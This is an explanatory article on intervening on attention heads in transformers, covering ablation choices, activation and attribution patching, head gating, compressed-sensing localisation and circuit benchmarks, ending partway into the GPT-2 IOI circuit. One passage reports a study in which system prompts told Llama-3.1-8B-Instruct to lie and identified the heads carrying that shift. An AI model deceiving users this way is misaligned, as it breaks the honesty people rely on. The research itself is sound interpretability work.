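# Are attention heads the most influential places to intervene in a transformer?

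## Transformer components and what it means to intervene on them

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind almost all current large language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces, at each position, a probability for every token that could come next. It does this with a stack of blocks, each containing an attention layer, which consists of several attention heads working in parallel, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer. The heads copy information from earlier positions to the current one, and the MLP layer processes each position separately.

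Anyone who has a model's weights can stop the computation partway, change some of the numbers and let it run on. Researchers do this to find out which parts of a model produce a behaviour, or to change the behaviour without retraining the whole model. Much of this work targets attention heads. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) traces how intervening on heads became a key method for testing causal claims about transformers. Whether heads are the most influential place to intervene depends on the alternatives considered and on the definition of influence.

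### What a block computes

The model first turns each token into a vector, its embedding. In Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google DeepMind, this vector has 5,376 entries and passes through 60 blocks, according to the dimensions in *Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once* (2026). Every layer adds something to it on the way. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream: at any point it is simply the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write the update that one block makes as

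$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_{j=1}^{J} a_{\ell j}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after block $\ell$ at one token position, $m_\ell$ is the output of the MLP layer and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of head $j$ out of $J$. The compact form hides an order of events. In the standard block, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out step by step, the heads go first, their outputs join the stream, and the MLP layer then takes the updated stream as its input. A change to a head therefore reaches the MLP layer of the same block.

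Inside a head, three learned matrices turn the stream at each position into a query, a key and a value. The head compares the query at the current position $i$ with the keys at all positions $k$ up to $i$ and converts the scores into weights $A_{ik}$ that sum to one. It then takes the weighted sum of the values and multiplies it by an output matrix $W_O$:

$$r_i = \sum_{k \le i} A_{ik}\, W_V\, x_k, \qquad a_i = W_O\, r_i$$

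Here $x_k$ is the stream at position $k$, after a normalisation step that rescales it. The literature uses "head output" for both $r$ and $a$, so it helps to check which one a paper means. In Gemma 4 31B, $r$, the vector before the output projection, has 256 or 512 entries, while $a$, the vector after it, has the full 5,376.

The original transformer design stacks the $r$ vectors of all the heads and multiplies the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that we can get exactly the same result by splitting this matrix into one block per head, multiplying each head's vector by its block, and summing the outputs. Without this identity, removing or replacing a single head would make little sense.

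The MLP layer is simpler. It multiplies the stream by a matrix and applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result. These entries are the layer's neurons. The layer then multiplies them by a second matrix to get back to the width of the stream.

Each component only adds to the residual stream, so the final scores for the next token are also a sum, with one term for each head, each MLP layer and the embedding. A head in block 10 can also matter a great deal through what the MLP layer in block 20 does with its output, but the head's term includes only its direct contribution. To measure the indirect effect, one has to change the head and run the rest of the model.

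### Four kinds of site and their sizes

The table gives the sizes for Gemma 4 31B, which has 50 local attention layers with a 1,024-token window and 10 global attention layers.

| Site | What it is | Numbers open to change at one token position |
|---|---|---|
| Attention head | One of 32 parallel units in an attention layer | 256 (local layers) or 512 (global layers), before $W_O$ |
| MLP layer | The feed-forward part of a block | 5,376 at its output |
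| Residual-stream subspace | A chosen set of directions in the stream | Anything from 1 to 5,376 |
| Bias term | A constant vector added inside a layer | 5,376 at a layer's output, the same for every token and every input |

Heads are small in other models too. Elhage and colleagues give 64 or 128 as common head sizes, usually between a tenth and a hundredth of the stream's width. Many models have hardly any bias terms. Ferrando and colleagues note that Llama, PaLM and OLMo leave them out of their attention matrices, so training an attention bias in such a model means adding a vector that the original training never had. Elhage and colleagues ignore biases in their analysis because one can always fold a bias into the weights by giving the stream an extra entry that always equals one. That is reasonable for understanding a model, but biases are still a fairly attractive target for someone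 who wants to change it, because they amount to only a few thousand trainable numbers per layer.

Comparing the effects of a head and an MLP layer without accounting for their sizes is unfair. Replacing the output of one local head changes the stream within at most 256 of its 5,376 dimensions, while replacing the output of an MLP layer can change all of them. The difference in weights is even larger. In a textbook block of width $d$ with 32 heads, the attention layer has $4d^2$ weights, or $d^2/8$ per head. The MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, which gives it $8d^2$ weights, 64 times as many as a single head. If replacing the MLP layer's output has a bigger effect, that may be only because the layer is bigger.

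The residual stream takes this to the extreme. Run a model on prompt A, and after block 20 overwrite the stream at every position with the stream from a prompt B of the same length. Block 21 and everything above it now have nothing of prompt A left to work with, and the model outputs exactly what it would have output for B. This works for any behaviour and after any block. (The smallest Gemma 4 models are a partial exception. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes extra embeddings for each layer and a shared cache of keys and values, which give prompt A a way around the overwritten stream.)

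So the full residual stream is the most influential site by construction, and comparing sites is meaningful only if we limit the size of the intervention. We could match interventions by the number of dimensions, the length of the added vector, the number of token positions or the number of trained parameters. Each choice is defensible, and there is no reason to expect them all to give the same ranking.

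### A head offset is a residual-stream offset

Suppose a researcher adds a constant vector $v$ to the output of head $h$, before the output projection. The attention layer then adds to the stream

$$\sum_{j} W_O^{j}\, r_j \;+\; W_O^{h}\, v$$

The first term is what the layer would have added without the intervention. The intervention adds only $W_O^{h} v$, so adding that vector directly to the residual stream just after attention would have the same effect.

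Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, state this about their own method, which makes LLaMA models more truthful by shifting the outputs of selected heads. However many heads they shift, each layer receives a single constant vector:

$$\alpha \sum_{h} W_O^{h}\,(\sigma_h\, \theta_h)$$

where $\theta_h$ is the direction of the shift for head $h$, $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along it and $\alpha$ sets the strength. They also note that one can store this vector permanently as a bias on the output projection. For constant offsets, then, steering at heads, steering in the residual stream just after attention and editing a bias term are the same operation.

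Head steering is a restricted form of residual-stream steering, because offsets at a few heads cannot reproduce every offset to the stream. An offset at one local head of the Gemma size can reach at most 256 of the stream's 5,376 dimensions. Adding heads increases the number of dimensions within reach. Since 21 times 256 is 5,376, offsets at 21 of a layer's 32 heads could in principle reach every direction, provided their output matrices do not overlap.

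Restricting an intervention to selected heads can still help. Li and colleagues tested LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions, and scored its answers on being both truthful and informative. The unmodified model scored 30.5%. Shifting every head raised this to 35.4%, and shifting only the selected heads raised it to 42.3%. By the argument above, both interventions amount to adding one constant vector per layer to the stream. Selecting heads helped find better vectors, but adding those vectors directly to the stream would have the same effect.

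Two details limit the scope of the argument. First, the vector enters between attention and the MLP layer, so it changes the input to that block's MLP layer, unlike a vector added after the MLP layer. Second, the argument covers only a head's output. *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts* (2025) describes trained vectors for a head's queries and keys, which change the weights $A_{ik}$ and so the positions from which the head copies. The effect on the stream then depends on the text at those positions, so no constant vector reproduces it. Removing or replacing a head's output also edits the stream, by $W_O(r' - r)$ if $r'$ replaces $r$, but this edit varies with the input.

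There is also a real exception, and it covers several current models. In the common "pre-norm" design, normalisation applies only to the input of each layer, and the derivation is exact. Some models also normalise the output of the attention layer before adding it to the stream, a placement that *Peri-LN* (2025) analyses. The attention block of Gemma 2, which *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) writes out in full, has in essence the form

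$$y = x + \mathrm{RMSNorm}\Big(\sum_j W_O^{j}\, r_j\Big)$$

RMSNorm divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned gain. An offset $v$ at one head is now normalized together with the other heads' outputs, so it changes the divisor. The length of its contribution to the stream therefore varies with the input, and the contributions of all the other heads are rescaled too. Because normalization limits the size of the layer's output, a very large $v$ mostly shrinks the other heads' contributions. The same steering strength at a head thus has a different effect in these models than in LLaMA, and a method moved between them should be retuned.

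*Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) lists OLMo 2, Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 among the models with output normalisation. *LayerRoPE* (2026) adds GLM-4 9B and specifies that OLMo 2 normalises only the output. Google DeepMind reports both input and output normalisation for Gemma 4, so the dimension count above holds for that model only up to the output normalisation. Gemma 1 and Qwen3.5-4B are plain pre-norm models, according to *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers* (2026).

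### Four meanings of influence

Researchers who call a component influential may mean that a behaviour fails without it. They test this by removing the component, which is called ablation. *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (2026) multiplies each head's output by a gate, which is zero for the heads it links to overconfident errors and one for the rest. Other researchers replace the output with its average over a dataset, because an output of zero may never occur when the model runs normally.

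It may instead mean that the component's activation carries the behaviour from one input to another. Todd and colleagues take a prompt $\tilde p$ whose worked examples have shuffled answers, so that the task is unclear, and replace the output of one head with that head's average $\bar a_{\ell j}$ over intact prompts. The head's indirect effect is the resulting gain in the probability of the right answer $y$:

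$$f(\tilde p \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar a_{\ell j})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

A component can be influential in the sense that replacing its activation with one from another run changes the model's output, which is what activation patching tests. It can also be influential because adding a vector at the component steers the model's behaviour, as in the truthfulness experiment of Li and colleagues, or because training it while the rest of the model stays fixed changes what the model does.

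A component can have one of these properties without the others. If two heads do the same job, removing either one may change little, a problem that Kadem and Zheng discuss, but patching one could still transfer the behaviour. A head may also supply something that later layers depend on for every input. Removing it breaks the behaviour along with much else, but patching it between two prompts does nothing because its output is the same on both. Successful steering shows that later layers respond to a direction, but not that the component ever produces that direction by itself.

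*Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests the gap between patching and training by comparing a base model with a version fine-tuned to follow instructions. The method copies the weights of one head or one MLP neuron from the fine-tuned model into the base model, keeps the input the same, and measures how far an internal direction associated with instruction following recovers. The results suggest that components in shallow layers likely carry what training changed, and that heads in the middle layers gather the signal and pass it on. A head can thus score highly under activation patching because it passes on a signal that other weights produced. The evidence covers one behaviour and relies on one chosen internal direction, but it's enough to show that a high activation patching score is a poor guide to which weights training changed.

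### Why researchers study heads, and the limit of a heads-only search

Researchers usually start with attention heads because only heads move information between token positions. If the answer at the end of a prompt depends on a word near the beginning, some head must have carried that information across. At least some heads are therefore necessary for any behaviour that depends on context, but this doesn't show whether they have more influence than the MLP layers that process the information before and after it moves.

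Convenience is also one reason for the focus on attention heads. Elhage and colleagues left MLP layers out of most of their analysis partly because they had had much less success understanding them, and they called the omission a major weakness of their work.

Later searches have often kept the restriction to attention heads. Todd and colleagues search only heads because heads move information between positions. In the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, they pick out 10 of 448 heads, whose summed average outputs form a "function vector" that can trigger a task in a new context. In *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) also search only heads in their study of step-by-step deduction in models such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. They find that about 3% of heads specialise in retrieving the facts and rules for each step. Switching off the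 identified heads lowers scores sharply on logic benchmarks but only slightly on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. This is good and fairly specific evidence that the models need these heads for logical reasoning.

Neither search can show that heads matter most, because neither included MLP layers. Heads were ranked only against other heads, and the ranking would look the same even if MLP layers had ten times the effect. Nguyen and colleagues justify the restriction to heads on the grounds that attention layers route information while MLP layers store facts, but that division is part of what a comparison would have to test.

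Sun and colleagues include both heads and MLP neurons among their candidates, so part of an MLP layer can rank as the most influential. But a single neuron contributes only one number times a fixed vector, far less than a head can. The components being compared are again unequal in size, and this time the difference favors the heads.

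## How the importance of a head is measured

Even when heads are compared only with each other, their ranking depends on how their importance is measured. To "remove" a head, researchers replace its output with another vector, because later layers still take input from it. The choice of vector can change the head's measured importance several-fold.

### Ablation and the choice of replacement

Write $A(x)$ for the head's output on prompt $x$, and $M(x \mid A := a)$ for the model's prediction when we overwrite that output with $a$. The importance of the head is then the average loss of the altered model, measured against the predictions of the unaltered one:

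$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\big(M(x \mid A := a),\; M(x)\big)$$

Zero ablation sets $a = 0$, which is easy to do, but zero has no special meaning inside a network. Suppose a head's output along some direction is between 9 and 11 on every prompt. Later layers learned to work with a value near 10. Zeroing the head removes that constant along with the variation around it, so the model may perform much worse even though the head carries almost no information about the prompt.

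Mean ablation keeps the constant by setting $a$ to the head's average output over a dataset, but the head may never produce that average on a real input. Resample ablation sets $a$ to the head's output on another prompt drawn at random. This value is realistic, but it comes from the wrong prompt, and later layers may act on it.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of damage here. One is deletion: the model loses what the head knew about the prompt. The other is spoofing: the replacement feeds later layers false or contradictory information. Only deletion tells us how much the head contributes. To keep spoofing as small as possible, they choose the constant that does the least harm:

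$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\big(M(x \mid A := a),\; M(x)\big)$$

No formula gives $a^*$, the constant that minimizes the loss, so it is estimated by gradient descent starting from the mean. Zero and mean ablation also insert a constant, so neither can produce a lower loss than the true $a^*$. Resampling can't either, because it averages the losses of many constants, and an average is never below its smallest term. If another method assigns a head more importance than optimal ablation does, the excess is therefore spoofing.

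Li and Janson compared the methods on the heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small (2019), using the indirect object identification (IOI) task. The model has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with the right name, in this case "John". Their standard of comparison was counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names.

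| Ablation | Replacement for the component's output | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | Loss under optimal ablation as a share of this method's loss (median component) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero vector | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean | Average over the task's prompts | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Resample | Output on a random prompt | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Counterfactual mean | Average over prompts with changed names | 0.833 | 31.7% |
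| Optimal | Least harmful constant | 0.907 | 100% |
| Counterfactual | Output on the same prompt with changed names | 1 | 88.9% |

For the median component, almost nine tenths of the damage from zeroing comes from the unsuitable replacement. Zeroing also distorts the order of the components, and with a correlation of 0.590, a head could move far up or down the list. These results come from one small model on one task, and counterfactual ablation, which changes only the names in the sentence, is itself only a reference measure. Still, I expect zero ablation to be the least trustworthy of these measures elsewhere too, because the reason it fails isn't specific to GPT-2 or to names.

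Optimal ablation assigns zero importance to a head whose output is the same on every prompt in the task, because the best constant to replace that output with is the output itself. Zero is the right answer if we want to know what the head contributes about the prompt, but we need a different measure to know whether the model would still work without the head.

### Activation patching in both directions

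Ablation shows that a head matters for something, but not which information it carries. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates how patching can help identify that information, using the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". When we overwrite activations with those from "The Louvre is in", the components that change the answer are the ones that deal with the landmark. When we instead use activations from an Italian version of the sentence, we find the components that track the language.

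Patching needs a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour, and a corrupted one, on which it doesn't. One direction, denoising, goes as follows:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save the output of every head.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and note the probability of the right answer.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, overwriting one head with its saved clean output, and note the probability again.
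4. Repeat step 3 for each head.

Here is an example with invented numbers. The right answer has probability 0.80 on the clean prompt and 0.10 on the corrupted one. After we patch one head, it has probability 0.31. The head's indirect effect, and its share of the gap between the two prompts, are

$$0.31 - 0.10 = 0.21, \qquad \frac{0.31 - 0.10}{0.80 - 0.10} = 30\%$$

The 30% figure depends on the scale. The same head closes 39% of the gap in log-odds and 54% in log-probability. All three scales rank the heads in the same order on a single pair of prompts, because each rises with the probability, but they may rank them differently when we average over many pairs.

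In noising, we instead put the head's corrupted output into the clean run and measure how much the probability falls. Heimersheim and Nanda show that denoising tests whether a head is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. If two heads do the same job, denoising either one restores the behaviour, but noising either one does nothing. In our example, the clean run might fall only from 0.80 to 0.78, which makes the same head responsible for 3% of the gap. If the model needs both heads together, noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising either one has no effect.

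Denoising also favours late components. A late head's saved output comes from a run in which everything before it was clean, so patching it in can restore the effects of many earlier components at once. A high score then doesn't mean that the head itself produced those effects. Path patching helps in such cases by letting a patch reach only one chosen later component.

The choice of corrupted prompt matters at least as much as the direction of patching. In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, replacing the names with new ones finds heads that carry the identity of the names. Keeping the names and swapping only the giver and the recipient finds heads that carry either the identity or the position of the recipient.

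### Averaging over a dataset

One pair of prompts says little, so researchers average. With $m$ for the chosen score, $x_i$ for the clean prompts and $\tilde x_i$ for their corrupted partners, the average indirect effect of head $h$ is

$$\mathrm{AIE}(h) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big[\, m\big(\tilde x_i \mid A_h := A_h(x_i)\big) - m(\tilde x_i) \Big]$$

Todd and colleagues rank their function-vector heads by an average of this kind.

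Positive and negative effects cancel in this average. A head that adds 0.2 on half the prompts and subtracts 0.2 on the other half gets a score of zero. Averaging the absolute values avoids this, but then that head gets the same score as one that adds 0.2 on every prompt. It seems best to report both averages.

In a recent example, Yang, Chan and colleagues (*Representations in Motion*, 2026) used 20 system prompts that told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to lie, with up to 100 true-or-false statements for each prompt. They then ran the model with an honest prompt and replaced the output of one head at a time with that head's mean output from the lying runs. Most heads had little or no effect on the answer, but a handful in the middle layers had a large effect. Patching the top-ranked heads together recovered most of the shift towards lying, whereas patching the same number of random heads did almost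 nothing. The random control is valuable because some head will rank first even if the differences between heads are only noise.

The drawback is the amount of compute required, because every head needs its own forward pass on every prompt. Testing the 1,024 heads of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 2,000 prompts takes about two million passes. Testing smaller units takes far more. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model.

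### Attribution patching: estimating every patch at once

Attribution patching replaces all these runs with one calculation. Fix the prompt, and treat the score as a function $m(a)$ of one head's output. Let $a$ be the head's original output and $a'$ the one we would patch in. A Taylor expansion around $a$ gives

$$m(a') - m(a) = \nabla m(a)\cdot(a'-a) \;+\; \tfrac12 (a'-a)^{\top} H\,(a'-a) \;+\; \dots$$

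where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Attribution patching keeps the first term and drops the rest:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}} = \nabla m(a)\cdot(a'-a)$$

In words, this is the gradient times the difference between the patched and original values. Estimating it for every head, MLP layer and neuron in the model takes two forward passes, one on each prompt to get $a$ and $a'$, and one backward pass to get the gradients. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, also score the connections between components this way and prune the weakest. Averaged over their tasks, this recovered known circuits better than the slower methods available at the time.

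The estimate is accurate only where the model's response is nearly linear. Kramár and colleagues describe two situations in which the estimate misses important components.

The first is saturated attention. When only one key changes, the attention weight is a sigmoid function of the score between query and key, and a sigmoid is almost flat at its ends. If the patch lowers the score from 6 (again an invented number) to 0, the attention weight drops from 0.998 to 0.5. But the slope at 6 is only 0.0025, so the linear estimate predicts a drop of 0.015, which is more than 30 times too small.

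The linear estimate can also fail when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component raises the score by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.95 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.05. If the linear estimate overstates the indirect part by just 5%, the estimated total is 0.0025, and the component is easily missed.

Their improved method, AtP\*, has a fix for each problem. For queries and keys, it recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the linear approximation only after that step, which adds less than two forward passes of computation. To deal with cancellation, it repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. A component whose effects cancel in the full calculation will usually show up when one of the layers is blocked. In the 12-billion-parameter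 model Pythia-12B, on the prompts where they report the ranks of attention components, most of the improvement came from the first fix. Kramár and colleagues still treat the result as a shortlist to check with real patches. They also patch random groups of the remaining components to estimate how large an effect the method could have missed.

The attention repair doesn't help with a head's output, because the output comes after the head's own softmax. Later layers can still make the estimated effect of patching that output wrong. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) argue that most of the error comes from non-linear responses further down the network. In a test on MLP neurons from three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated ($r = 0.04$). A correction based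 on the local curvature produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction. Zhang and Wang count AtP\* among these local fixes, which is fair to its attention repair but less so to its other repair, which works on downstream layers.

Their remedy is to put the second-order term back. Its size relative to the first-order estimate also serves as a warning:

$$\tilde R = \frac{\big|(a'-a)^{\top} H\,(a'-a)\big|}{2\,\big|\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}\big|}$$

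If the value is far below 1, the estimate is probably sound, but near 1 the error may be as large as the estimate. For large patches, the change can be split into several smaller steps, each corrected separately. With five steps, this cut the error on Llama-3.1-8B by up to 82%. I'm less sure when one would use the correction, because it takes a forward pass and two backward passes for one component, while patching that component exactly takes a single forward pass. Unless many components can share the work, it seems simpler to patch the doubtful heads exactly.

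### Learning a gate for every head

All of these measures change one head at a time. Causal Head Gating, which Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, introduce, adjusts all heads together. It multiplies each head's output by a gate $G_{\ell h}$ between 0 and 1, keeps the model's weights frozen, and trains only the gates, one number per head. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(G) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x; G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{\ell, h} \sigma^{-1}(G_{\ell h})$$

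The first term rewards gates that make the right text $y$ more likely. If a head makes no difference to the task, this term leaves its gate wherever it happens to be, and a gate near 1 would then mean nothing. The second term (in which $\sigma^{-1}$ is a clipped inverse sigmoid) settles such cases with a slight push. Nam and colleagues first train the gates without it. From that common starting point they train twice more, once with positive $\lambda$, which pushes gates open and gives $G^+$, and once with negative $\lambda$, which pushes them shut and gives $G^-$. The two results sort the heads:

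- A facilitating head stays open even under pressure to close. Its score is $G^-$.
- An interfering head stays shut even under pressure to open. Its score is $1 - G^+$.
- An irrelevant head goes whichever way the pressure pushes it. Its score is $G^+(1 - G^-)$.

A head with $G^+ = 0.95$ and $G^- = 0.05$, for instance, scores 0.90 for irrelevance and 0.05 for each of the others.

Nam and colleagues fitted gates for four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on mathematical, syntactic and commonsense reasoning, ten times for each combination of model and task. They then switched heads off in order of their scores. As predicted, the right answer became less likely without facilitating heads, more likely without interfering ones, and stayed about as likely as before without irrelevant ones. On syntax and commonsense, 63.0% and 64.6% of heads scored at least 0.5 for irrelevance, and around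 a quarter scored that high for facilitation. More heads were facilitating on mathematics, at 52.6%.

Across ten repeated fits on syntax, 68% to 73% of heads (depending on the model) counted as facilitating at least once, but at most 1.5% did so every time. The results were more consistent on mathematics, where 18% to 38% of heads counted as facilitating in all ten fits. So a model seems to contain several sets of heads that can do the same job, and a single fit finds one of them. Calling a head "facilitating" means little without saying which other heads were active.

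Gating agrees with patching to some extent. Nam and colleagues repeated the function-vector experiment of Todd and colleagues on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Heads whose average indirect effect was more than three standard deviations above the mean had clearly higher facilitation scores than the rest. Nam and colleagues used each head's highest score over ten fits, which inflates the scores, but they did this for both groups.

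A variant of the method trains the gates to preserve the model's performance on one version of a task and destroy it on another. One version gave the model ten worked examples, and the other gave it a written instruction and one example. Gates trained on five word tasks carried over to a sixth. When they suppressed the instructed version, accuracy at turning singulars into plurals fell from 98% to 0% with an instruction, but only to 92% with worked examples. Suppressing the version with worked examples separated the two much less cleanly, since accuracy fell to 0% with worked examples but also dropped from 98% to 21% with an instruction.

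### Finding a few heads from group ablations

If only a few heads matter for a task, there is no need to test every head separately. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, borrow a technique from signal processing that recovers a mostly empty signal from few measurements. They zero a random group of heads, record the model's accuracy, and repeat with other groups. Each run gives one equation:

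$$y_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j} \Phi_{ij}\, x_j + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $y_i$ is the accuracy in run $i$, $\beta_0$ is the baseline, $\Phi_{ij}$ is 1 if the run switches off head $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $x_j$ is the unknown effect of that head. With 100 runs and 1,024 heads, there are far too few equations to solve for the effects directly. The Lasso, a form of regression that penalises the sum of the $|x_j|$, sets most of the $x_j$ to zero and so leaves only a few important heads. Bair and colleagues then take the five heads with the most negative coefficients. They got better results when each head was switched off in about the same number of runs.

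The tests covered six Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and 512 to 1,920 heads. The table gives the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, after zeroing five heads.

| Capability | Drop on the task, across the six models | Largest drop on general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 22.8 to 60.5 | 1.3 |
| Code (MBPP) | 6.9 to 49.0 | 3.7 |
| Swearing | 21.8 to 80.0 | 1.5 |
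| Rhyming | 17.4 to 32.7 | 3.6 |

These are large and specific effects for five heads. They also carry over between tests. In Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing the heads found on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, lowers the score on a separate arithmetic test by 60.2 points. But some of the specificity comes from how the heads are chosen, because Bair and colleagues filter out what they call universal heads, whose removal damages many tasks at once. Zeroing a single universal head in the second layer of the same model lowers scores by 81.3 points on mathematics and 37.9 on general benchmarks. Zero ablation may exaggerate this, because a head whose output is nearly constant would look the same as a universal head. Mean ablation would be an easy way to check.

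Compressed sensing needs far fewer evaluations than testing every head. In a comparison on the mathematics heads of Llama-3.1-8B, it took 100 evaluations, and removing the heads it selected lowered GSM8K accuracy by 48.4 points. Testing every head once took 1,024 evaluations and gave a drop of 47.9 points. Testing every head, removing the one whose loss lowered accuracy most, and repeating until five were removed took 5,120 evaluations and gave a drop of 55.4 points.

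The two methods differ much more in which heads they list than in how much damage removing those heads does. With 100 evaluations, compressed sensing found on average only a third of the top five heads from the one-by-one search, and with 300 it found about half. Bair and colleagues say this is because two heads alone account for a drop of 35 points, so the other three places on the list are mostly noise. Compressed sensing also assumes that the effects of heads add up, which fails when one head takes over the work of another. I would trust the top one or two heads on such a list and treat the rest as candidates.

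### Attention weights and probes

Attention weights show which positions a head reads from, and inspecting them takes less compute than intervening on the head. But the head's contribution from position $k$ is the weight times $W_O W_V x_k$, which can be close to zero even when the weight is large. The weights also don't show how later layers use the result.

Bair and colleagues have an example for each side. The two strongest mathematics heads in Llama-3.1-8B are ones that Nikankin and colleagues had already picked out in a study of arithmetic, where one attends mainly to the first number and the other to the second. Here the weights point to the right heads. Head 31 in the first layer, on the other hand, attends overwhelmingly to the marker at the start of the text, which has no content. Going by its weights, we would probably dismiss it, yet zeroing it costs 47.0 points on code. (It is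 another of the universal heads, so the same doubt about zero ablation applies.)

Probe accuracy shows whether a simple classifier can read some property from an activation. Nam and colleagues list the usual problems: a weak probe can miss information that is there, a strong one can learn the property by itself, and success doesn't mean that the model uses the information in either case. For example, in the lying experiment of Yang and colleagues, classifiers trained on the residual stream separated true from false statements well both when the model answered honestly and when it lied, even though its answers were opposite. Probes are still commonly used to select heads for steering, where the aim is to find a useful direction rather than a cause.

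### Comparing the methods on a benchmark

With so many measures, one would like to know which of them finds the right components. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare them. It has one track for causal variables and one for circuits, meaning sets of components and connections that perform a task. In the circuit track, a method ranks all the connections in a model. The evaluation keeps the top fraction $k$, patches everything else with activations from a counterfactual prompt, and computes how much of the model's behaviour survives:

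$$f(C_k) = \frac{m(C_k) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

The score $m$ is the logit difference between two competing answers, $C_k$ is the circuit, $N$ the full model and $\varnothing$ the model with everything patched. Mueller and colleagues compute $f$ for circuits from 0.1% of the connections up to all of them and summarise the curve in two ways:

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

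CPR, the circuit performance ratio, is high when a method finds the components that help with the task. It can exceed 1 because a circuit without interfering components may do better than the whole model. CMD, the circuit-model distance, is low when the circuit reproduces the model's behavior, including its mistakes.

EAP-IG-inputs, a refined form of attribution patching for connections, performed best on average. It takes gradients at five points between the two prompts instead of at one point, which reduces the error from curvature. On IOI, its CMD was between 0.01 and 0.04 for the four models, compared with roughly 0.7 for random circuits. Plain attribution patching was often nearly as good.

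Exact patching of each connection did not always give the best result. On IOI it had a CMD of 0.02 for GPT-2 small but 0.49 for Qwen-2.5 0.5B, where plain attribution patching did better, at 0.15. Part of the reason may be that exact patching takes more compute, so Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples. But the benchmark removes thousands of connections at once, and even a perfect measurement of each connection alone doesn't predict the effect of that. Information flow routes, which rank connections by the similarity of activation vectors without any intervention, mostly beat random circuits but did much worse than the attribution methods.

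*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a shared task later that year, in which three teams entered eight further methods. Nikankin and colleagues had especially strong CMD scores. They drop connections whose effect changes sign when they resample the data, and choose from the rest more carefully than by taking those ranked highest. Mondorf and colleagues combined four methods and had the strongest CPR scores, for example 2.43 on IOI with GPT-2 small against 1.85 for EAP-IG-inputs, but they submitted the combination for only three pairs of model and task. Arad and colleagues conclude that no method is a clear winner, since the best one depends on the metric.

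The results for whole components matter more for ranking heads, and they are weaker. Attribution patching of whole heads and MLP layers had a CMD between 0.28 and 0.69, partly because including one head counts as including every connection that leads out of it. On multiple-choice questions with Llama-3.1-8B, however, scoring whole components with the refined gradients did better, with a CPR of 1.87 against 1.05 for EAP-IG-inputs. Heads and MLP layers are ranked together here, unlike in the heads-only searches, but the published scores evaluate the methods and don't show which kind of component ranked higher.

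## Backup heads and unstable rankings

Even an exact ablation with a well-chosen replacement can give a misleading picture of what a head does. The ablation alters the residual stream for the rest of the model, and later components often compensate for part of the change. A head that normally contributes a lot can therefore look dispensable. Researchers first encountered this problem in the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI), the name-completion task from the previous section.

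### The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) studies how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the recipient's name a higher logit (the raw score it turns into a probability) than the giver's 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56.

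They worked backwards from the output. With path patching they first looked for heads that change the two logits directly, and then for the heads that feed those. The resulting circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven groups. Five of the groups carry out a simple procedure:

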